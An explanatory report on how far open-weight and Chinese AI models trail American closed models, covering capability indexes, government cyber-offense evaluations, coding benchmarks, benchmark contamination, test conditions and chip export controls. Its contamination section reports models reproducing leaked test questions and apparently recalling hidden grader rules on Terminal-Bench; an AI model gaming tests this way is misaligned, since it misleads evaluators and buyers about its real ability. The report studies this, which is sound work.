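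An open model can pass this test even if it is probably weaker, because the rule only requires that the closed model be "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those refits. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

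Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in the data, shows where the extra two months come from. It was released on 20 April and scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Going by best estimates, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release and more than six by the end of May. But its range also includes the scores of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), so K2.6 may count as level with some of them under the generous rule.

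In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about seven points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The choice of rule alone changes the result by two months, and the 90% confidence interval for the newer point gap, 7 to 11, includes the older value. The older figure is also an average over almost three years, while the newer one covers five months.

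Epoch AI found a longer lag between countries. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Part of the difference arises because the open-weight group includes Western models such as Meta's Llama, which can only bring that group's best score closer to the frontier. The Chinese average also includes a slow start, since no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Epoch also used a different rule for ties, counting a Chinese model as level with an American one only if their scores were within one point, which is far narrower than the uncertainty in most scores.

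Epoch's estimates of three months for open models and seven months for Chinese models probably differ mainly because of the rule used to measure the gap. Epoch writes that the gap between the countries closely resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The six months it found under the stricter rule in 2026 is also close to the seven-month average. The two estimates therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that Chinese models are twice as far behind as open ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a wider range of four to eight months, based on external data.

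Epoch's general figure predates Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated an ECI score of 155.5 for K3 from early test results. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were 161 and 133 days old, respectively, when K3 launched. Those ages give the table's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

That range reflects only the spacing between American releases, not the uncertainty in K3's score, which had a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's May data, the low end is about the level of GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, and the high end is the level of GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from about three to seven months. The early results also leaned towards mathematics and factual knowledge, and mathematics is one of K3's weak areas, so the estimate may somewhat overstate the lag.

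Dates inferred from ECI scores are approximate because Epoch keeps re-estimating the scores. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 152.0 in the data for the US–China comparison and 153.7 in the data from May. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a further change to the calculation, intended to estimate uncertainty better.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking ability has been measured more carefully than any other skill, because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one. AISI used two kinds of test in its July study.

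The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. There were four levels of difficulty: 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The match at the expert level is the least certain because there were only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

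The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release, so V4 Pro's lag on this network was more than seven months. AISI's headline range of four to seven months excludes this result, although the result is consistent with the eight-month lag CAISI found for V4 Pro.

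AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model may also stall because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it loses track of a long plan, and the number of completed steps doesn't show which. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3 came out just before AISI published, and the institute tested it jointly with CAISI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading American models:

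| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |

ExploitBench is a public test built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack, and Kimi K3's 32% score came entirely from such progress. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, full control over what the target program runs, on any of the flaws. The most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

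K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network, but less reliably than the two best closed models. It succeeded in one of its ten attempts, while they succeeded in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself when directed to and given initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are limited evidence of how the models would perform against real networks.

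The assessment was preliminary and does not give the lag in months. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on, so they may get less help with security work than the scores suggest.

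These results were soon out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Z.ai's own results, in which the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 score matches what the two institutes had measured, which makes the GLM-5.3 score easier to believe. If it is right, the gap between the best open-weight model and the July average of the leading American models halved within about five weeks, from 44 points to 22. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws, but remained behind both at turning flaws into working attacks.

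Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier, judging by GLM-5.3, vary by source. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected defenders. The paper describes both models as having strong abilities to build complete attacks on their own. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights 143 days (just under five months) after that announcement. However, having the same kind of ability is a looser standard than having the same score, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

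Barry combined cyber benchmark scores into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that means January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's results on short tasks, where the older and clearly weaker GLM-5.2 had already matched the closed models of February. It fits better with AISI's network test, where GLM-5.2 matched a model from November 2025. Open-weight models seem to catch up faster on individual security skills than on complete attacks.

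### Coding, office work, mathematics and science

Late in 2025, Chinese models were nearly level with American ones at answering questions but weaker at work that takes many steps. That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking against GPT-5. Kimi was within 5 percentage points of GPT-5 on three tests of general and scientific knowledge. It trailed by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and by 15 and 34 points on two hacking tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring were broadly similar.

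Kimi K3 broke this pattern in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it scored 1,679 in Arena's front-end coding comparison, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. By Arena's formula, a 48-point lead means K3 would win about 57% of votes against Fable 5. According to scaling01, K3 also performed about as well as Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write the low-level code that makes AI programs run efficiently on graphics processors.

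K3's 39% score is from FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of expert mathematics problems. The best American models solved about 90% of the problems at that level. On FrontierMath, K3 also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. K3 was therefore more than seven months behind in mathematics, although it was not behind in designing web pages.

The contrast is even clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October. Franzen collected results for it from Artificial Analysis and Moonshot's own launch material. Surge AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, has tested the model on a harder kind of programming. The table compares K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Intelligence Index at the time.

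| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long coding projects | 52% | 46% | Moonshot |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about documents | 31% | 26% | Artificial Analysis |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 73% | 70% | Artificial Analysis |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Analysing financial documents | 64% | 62% | Moonshot |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding from a command line | 66% | 66% | Moonshot |
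| BenchCAD | Reconstructing 3D objects | 93% | 96% | Moonshot |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 25% | 32% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 52% | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 38% | 63% | Moonshot |
| sudo L7 | Engineering judgment | 17% | 46% | Surge AI |

On coding from a command line and on office work, K3.1 Pro was about as good as the best closed models available that month. Moonshot AI puts it just behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 65.7% against 66.4%, and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, the best result in its own tests. Moonshot's comparisons mix its own tests with scores published elsewhere, and the software around the models differed, so a lead of two or three points means little.

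K3.1 Pro was clearly behind on the hardest science questions. Comparing it with K3, released three months earlier, suggests that Moonshot's extra training, mainly on practical tasks, helped much less with difficult science. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67% and the one on AutomationBench-AA from 58% to 73%. Scores rose by only five points on Humanity's Last Exam and by two each on CritPt and SciCode (a test of scientific programming). One round of such training can evidently close a large gap in practical work within three months.

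Easy tests may also have hidden part of the knowledge gap in 2025. GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and the older DeepSeek V3.1 all scored between 89% and 90% on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

The gap also varies between kinds of coding task. Terminal-Bench Science also has the model work from a command line, but on scientific problems, and K3.1 Pro scored 25 points below Opus 5.5 and 30 below GPT-6 Astra. Surge AI's sudo L7, named after a job grade for very senior engineers, has 60 tasks in which a model must navigate unfamiliar software, choose a design, spot hidden risks and recognize when working code is still a bad idea. K3.1 Pro scored 17%, about a third of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 51%, although the two models were nearly level on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder scored only 16%, so this test shows a lead for Anthropic and OpenAI over everyone else rather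 than a specifically Chinese lag.

Image tasks have been studied less. In September, Epoch AI reported on a test in which models answer questions about 60 photos of IKEA furniture being assembled. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The photos show only three pieces of furniture, so the figure is rough.

In late 2026, Chinese open-weight models were at most a few weeks behind the US frontier at automating office software and routine programming. A laboratory that needs help with research mathematics or scientific computing can expect a lag of half a year or more, and might benefit from testing a closed model too.

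### The dispute over whether the gap is closing

Kimi K3 prompted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, to publish a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that the gap, previously six to eight months, had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". As evidence, the article cites K3's first place in front-end coding and its rank on the Intelligence Index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

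On that index the claim is correct. Fable 5 was 37 days old when K3 launched and GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old. But other general indexes gave different answers for the same model on the same day:

| Index | First closed model at K3's level or above | Its age when K3 launched |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 | 37 days |
| Progress Index | GPT-5.5 | 84 days |
| ECI (preliminary) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

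Each row covers the same model on the same date, so the spread from five weeks to more than four months must come from the tests and how they are combined. According to scaling01, work by AI agents and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time. Moonshot's own launch benchmarks were similarly weighted, with 24 of the 35 testing agents or vision and none testing cybersecurity or long documents. Even so, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35. On the ECI, a broader measure, K3's lag was within the 4-to-14-month range that Epoch had found for Chinese models since 2023, near the short end.

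Dborin found that the trend in open-weight models' lag depends on which measures are used. Around June 2026 he plotted their lag on the Intelligence Index, which had shrunk steadily since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. He then repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis published, and the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

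Dborin's forecast for the headline index was close. In the spring, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points, 54 to 60, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Opus 5.5 on a newer version of the index, and Willison noted that no open-weight model had come so close before. This is strong evidence that the gap has closed in the kinds of work the index favours, but it does not show whether the flat average over 18 measures has also begun to fall.

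AISI and CAISI seem to contradict each other more directly. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. The Decoder reads CAISI's chart from May as showing American models pulling away. The findings conflict partly because AISI measures the gap in months and CAISI measures it in points, but the dates of the models they compared explain more of the conflict. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and CAISI's comparison included GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

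Epoch's index provides little evidence that the gap in general ability had widened by July. The average gap was seven points up to October 2025 and eight in early 2026. At launch, K3 scored between four and five points below Fable 5's 160, though launch-day figures favor open models.

In the autumn, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but that percentage can't be converted into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. That is a warning about the future, so the current lag could still be short.

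Better-matched dates and tasks would settle most of these disagreements. Evaluators would still have to decide which American models to count and when two uncertain scores are equal, and the second choice moved Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six. Epoch AI warns that it may understate the gap because leading companies do not always release their best models. Mythos Preview is the clearest case. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, about the level that first became available to the public 63 days later with Fable 5. Including Mythos Preview would not change K3's look-back lag, because K3 was well below that level, but it would add about two months to the time that open-weight models take to catch up with the best American model of the spring.

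## How to check that a test score reflects real ability

The lags in the previous two sections rest on the assumption that a model with a higher score is better at the work. That assumption fails if the model saw the questions during training, if the evaluators ran the models under unequal conditions, or if skill on the test doesn't carry over to the job. Exposure to the questions is the first thing to check, because a score on a leaked test means little however carefully the evaluators ran it.

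### Exposure to the test

Developers collect training text from the internet, which also contains the questions of public benchmarks and often the answers. A model that has memorised them can score well without having the skill being tested, a problem researchers call contamination. "Benchmaxxing" is a milder problem, in which a developer creates many tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and trains a model on them. The training data doesn't include the real questions, but the model's score rises faster than its general ability.

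Both faults should make a model look better on public tests than on tests its developer cannot see. The analysis of 17 benchmarks that timed DeepSeek-R1 against o1-preview found this pattern. It used about 110 measurements of how long open models took to reach a score a closed model had already reached. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. From mid-2024 onwards, the result was nearly the same for Chinese open models alone. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

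Leaks are only one possible explanation for the extra four months. The public group consists mostly of exam questions and mathematics problems, while the private group includes abstract puzzles, research mathematics and long software tasks. Open models could be weaker at the private group's tasks even if none of the tests had leaked.

Other biases may overstate the private gap. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and evaluators have sent ARC-AGI puzzles through closed companies' services, so some closed models may have had an advantage. Evaluators also tend to run open models through third-party hosts to keep their tasks secret, and a faulty host lowers the score. The data has weaknesses too. Several of the public scores come from the developers, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, first decided which measurements to accept. The human researchers overruled it only to add measurements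 it had rejected.

Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four Chinese base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and its reference answer.

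| Base model | HumanEval (short programs) leaked | GSM8K (school mathematics) leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 7% | 5% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 80% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Baidu's model falls from first place to last when the averages are corrected for leaked questions. One of its outputs repeats a spelling mistake from the original test. The corrected averages are probably too low, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. A low leak rate also doesn't prove that the training data was free of test questions.

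The experiment cannot show that Chinese models are more contaminated than American ones, because it included no American model. The method needs a downloadable base model, and American companies with closed models don't publish theirs. The experiment does show large differences in contamination between Chinese developers, so Baidu's result isn't a reason to discount DeepSeek's scores.

Leaked test questions can raise a score a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on about 13,700 examples, including three copies of six whole benchmarks, averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%.

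Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 67% on the command-line coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Kimi K3 scored only 13%. The concern is that K3.1 Pro may be recalling rules from the hidden programs that grade the tasks. R40 Research reported in November that K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in those programs in 23% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When R40 edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old one. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and found signs of recall on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. On a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the grader checks, although none of them appear in the instructions.

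This weakens the evidence for K3.1 Pro's jump in practical skill but does not remove it. Even if K3.1 Pro passed all of those 23% of attempts only because it remembered the rule, its score without them would still be about 44%, more than three times K3's. The effect of remembered rules could be larger if the model also used some that it never wrote down.

Changing the tasks slightly is another way to look for memorisation. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks, which Epoch AI says were written from scratch to limit contamination. A variant called MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, K3.1 Pro fell from 84% on the originals to 68% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 76% to 63%. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, and the tests again included no American model for comparison. Still, even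 tasks written from scratch may soon end up in the training data of later models.

The best comparison of the two countries' models is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. It replaced an earlier set of programming tasks with new ones, and Cognition ran the same models on both sets.

| Model | Old version | New version | Share of old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
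| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5.5 by 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one. But the new tasks are also larger and test more of what a careful programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug wherever else it occurs. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar tasks and harder ones. Google's model also lost almost half its score, so the clearest divide separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else.

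A reader should first compare the date of the test with the end of the model's training data. The finance benchmark in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) stayed off the public web until its formal release, and the paper also compares models with different training cut-offs to check whether test questions leaked into training data. Automatic leak detectors are less reliable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a short round of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from them. Developers can also search their own training data for paraphrases and exact copies of test questions, as Nvidia did for 30 benchmarks in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). A buyer can reasonably ask for the results of such a search.

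### Test conditions

Most current models reason in writing before they answer, and users can often set the level of reasoning effort. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran all its Kimi K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, and that K3 typically used many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. A customer who picks a lower setting to save time or money should expect lower scores than the published ones.

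Token use varies widely even among one company's models. In Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes failed because it reached its output limit. The test now gives every model eight hours per task, so frontier models rarely run out of time. A company whose software stops a job after ten minutes may see quite different results.

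Refusals can lower the scores of closed models. Terminal-Bench reports that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals or answers that exceeded the token limit. Tabbit, a website that summarised the technical report for Moonshot's K3, notes a disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards might have interfered with Moonshot's own comparison. A company choosing a product should count refusals as failures, because its staff will run into them too, but someone estimating how far Chinese developers are behind in ability should leave them out.

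The software around the model, often called the harness, determines which tools the model can use, how it sees files and what happens when its memory fills up. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers often publish coding results with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling settings. Changing the harness can make almost no difference to the score. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% with a simple public one, according to Tabbit. But a harness can also raise a score because it was tuned on the test itself. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* describes a 17-hour automated run that adjusted Cline's coding tool for K3, which then scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A customer with other tasks may not get the same benefit.

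Luck also affects scores. Backboard, another software vendor, reported that K3 solved 81 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (91%) but warned that it does not do so every time. Backboard made one attempt per task, whereas an official entry needs at least five. With 89 tasks, the margin of error is about six points either way, so Moonshot's 88.3%, Cline's 88.8% and Backboard's 91% are too close to tell apart.

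Many companies run open-weight models, which creates a problem that closed models mostly avoid. A host may compress the weights too far, use the wrong settings or mishandle the format the model uses to call other software. The model still writes fluent answers, so the customer may blame it for the host's mistake.

Moonshot AI already had a tool for checking how other hosts ran Kimi K2, and it built a broader one after users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. The company then found a stark difference between the scores of its own service and a third-party one on a public benchmark. After testing more hosts, it concluded that such differences were widespread. The broader tool has six checks, including a test of tool calls and a long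 mathematics test that reveals faults that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

Tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run a search or edit a file, are easy to break. *Chasing 100% Accuracy* comes from the project behind vLLM, a popular free program for running models. It reports that across 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service for its K2 model made 1,286 valid tool calls and none with a format error. But when an engineer first ran K2's public weights on vLLM, the results were so poor that he called the setup "broken".

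Moonshot's complaints about other hosts deserve some caution, because it gains when customers distrust them, but anyone can repeat the check. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends a host 2,000 of Moonshot's test requests and compares its decisions about whether to call a tool with those of the official service. Its main result, the F1 score, is twice the number of requests on which both services call a tool, divided by the sum of the numbers on which each does. If the official service calls a tool on 640 requests, the host on 600, and both on 540, F1 is 1,080/1,240, or 87%. Even a faultless host would probably score below 100%, because the model's output is partly random.

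Faults may also occur when a model is tested on its developer's own service. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, reports many complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to benchmarks, and adds that errors on Alibaba's own service may have caused some of the model's strange behaviour.

### Transfer to paid work

Nathan Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, but in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. He expects closed models to win where one person keeps bringing new problems, as office workers do with an assistant, and open models to spread in repetitive automation. Mowshowitz likewise expected Kimi K3 to do modestly worse in practice than on its benchmarks.

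Cloutier, Kan and colleagues seem to disagree in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026. They call GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that built Anthropic's business. As evidence of demand, they report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. K3 may even score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of coding, research and banking tests.

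The SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable for its daily work, citing Anthropic's better surrounding products and the limits of benchmarks as a guide to real work. So the two sides disagree more about which jobs matter most than about the models. An open model can do much of the paid work that people already give to AI and still fail more often when a job is new or poorly specified.

Tests based on professional work mostly support Lambert's view for hard jobs. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, introduced a benchmark of expert tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and software. The best model solved only 12% of the tasks. Even after excluding the three fields in which safety filters hold back some closed models, Kan and colleagues found open-weight models "meaningfully behind" those of OpenAI and Anthropic. They said the same of models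 from SpaceX and Meta. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so the benchmark cannot distinguish between them in those fields.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. The top five models are all closed and American, with scores from 66% to 76% and margins of error of about five points. This ranking does not show how far behind the best Chinese model is. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did much better on a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey. According to Mowshowitz, it came first by a wide margin in the share of tasks that met every requirement. When each requirement was counted separately, it led by only one point, 94.6% to 93.6%, and he wanted someone to double-check the result.

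User reports on K3 are mixed. Mowshowitz collected them during the model's first days, when its servers were overloaded. One user called it the first open model that deserved its benchmark ranking. Another found that it got only 70 to 90% of the way to what he wanted on every request. A third gave a hard machine-learning design problem to three models and judged K3's answer unworkable and Fable's simple and workable. These samples are small and self-selected. Public praise for K3.1 Pro calls for extra caution because Franzen reported allegations of paid influencers around its launch.

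On current evidence, buyers can trust published scores more for repetitive, well-specified work than for long jobs with unstated requirements. The 17-benchmark analysis speculates that the gap on real tasks is larger than even its private tests show, because companies with closed models learn from more business customers. No study has measured this directly.

### A private test on one's own tasks

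Rankings can reverse from one task to the next. Fronset's *A Model's Best Task Says Little About Yours* gives Claude Opus 5.5 9.93 out of 10 for turning source material into structured data, but 6.18 for judging relevance across a large set of texts. On choosing and ordering topics, GLM-5.3 scored 8.86 and GPT-6 Sol 7.17. Fronset sells help with choosing models, but a company can check the point cheaply with its own work:

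1. Collect at least 100 past tasks that have never been public, with easy and hard ones in the proportions in which they normally arrive.
2. Before running anything, write down what counts as a finished task, including requirements that staff would take for granted. Use a program to check the results where possible. Otherwise, hide the models' names from the people who grade them.
3. Use the host, effort setting, time limit and software planned for real use. If the host is a third party, first compare it with the developer's service on harmless public tasks. Send confidential tasks only to services approved for that data.
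4. Give every model the same tasks, and repeat some of them to see how much the results vary. Count refusals, time-outs and lost requests as failures. In Fronset's comparison of topic choices, only 85% of GLM-5.3's calls and 69% of GPT-6 Sol's returned an answer, and the scores ignore the rest.
5. Keep the tasks private and run them again whenever the model, the host or the software changes. Security flaws need separate tests.

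The number of tasks determines how small a difference the test can detect. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24/100), or just under 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. With 400 tasks it is about 5 points, and with 25 it is about 19. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. A hundred tasks from the same project provide less information than a hundred from different projects, and ten runs of one task don't count as ten tasks.

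Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the gap. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the closed model alone solves 20 and the open model alone solves 8. The closed model leads by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It is probably better, but its true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. A company that would switch to the open model for any gap under 5 points needs to test more tasks before deciding.

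## How to judge whether the gap will last

A company can measure today's gap by testing models on its own tasks, but its software may stay in use for years. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, even though their developers have far less computing power. Something else must be making up for much of that shortfall, and the future size of the gap depends on whether it can continue.

### Computing power and chips

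Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. The comparison leaves out Chinese technology giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, which own large data centres. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall ratio has changed little, which would explain why the lag has not changed much either.

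Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have increasingly rented these chips in other countries. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States need an American licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent's president said the shortage of computing power could delay a future generation of its model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans.

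Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to nearly triple during 2027, from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.8 million. Losing that growth could hurt Chinese developers more than losing the capacity they already rent.

Some restricted chips have also reached China itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. Part of the evidence is public trade data, in which China reports 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where a server goes first and China records where it was made, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia appear in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. Their average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit suggests AI servers.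 But the trade category also includes ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese labs have kept pace partly by using chips that the US government is now trying harder to keep from them.

Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025 but has stopped shipping its H200 chips there, and Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make up the shortfall. According to Kok and colleagues, the leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, is working at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Beijing is adding to the shortage for now by urging companies to buy Chinese chips and withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

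The experts in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the American limits to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to speed up its chip programme. Investors are betting on the second effect. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares in companies that supply Huawei's Ascend chips surged, though the gains reflect expectations rather than working chips.

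The shortage could affect open-weight models more than Chinese AI as a whole. Moonshot makes the strongest open-weight model, and an analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from their larger Chinese rivals.

### How quickly efficient methods spread

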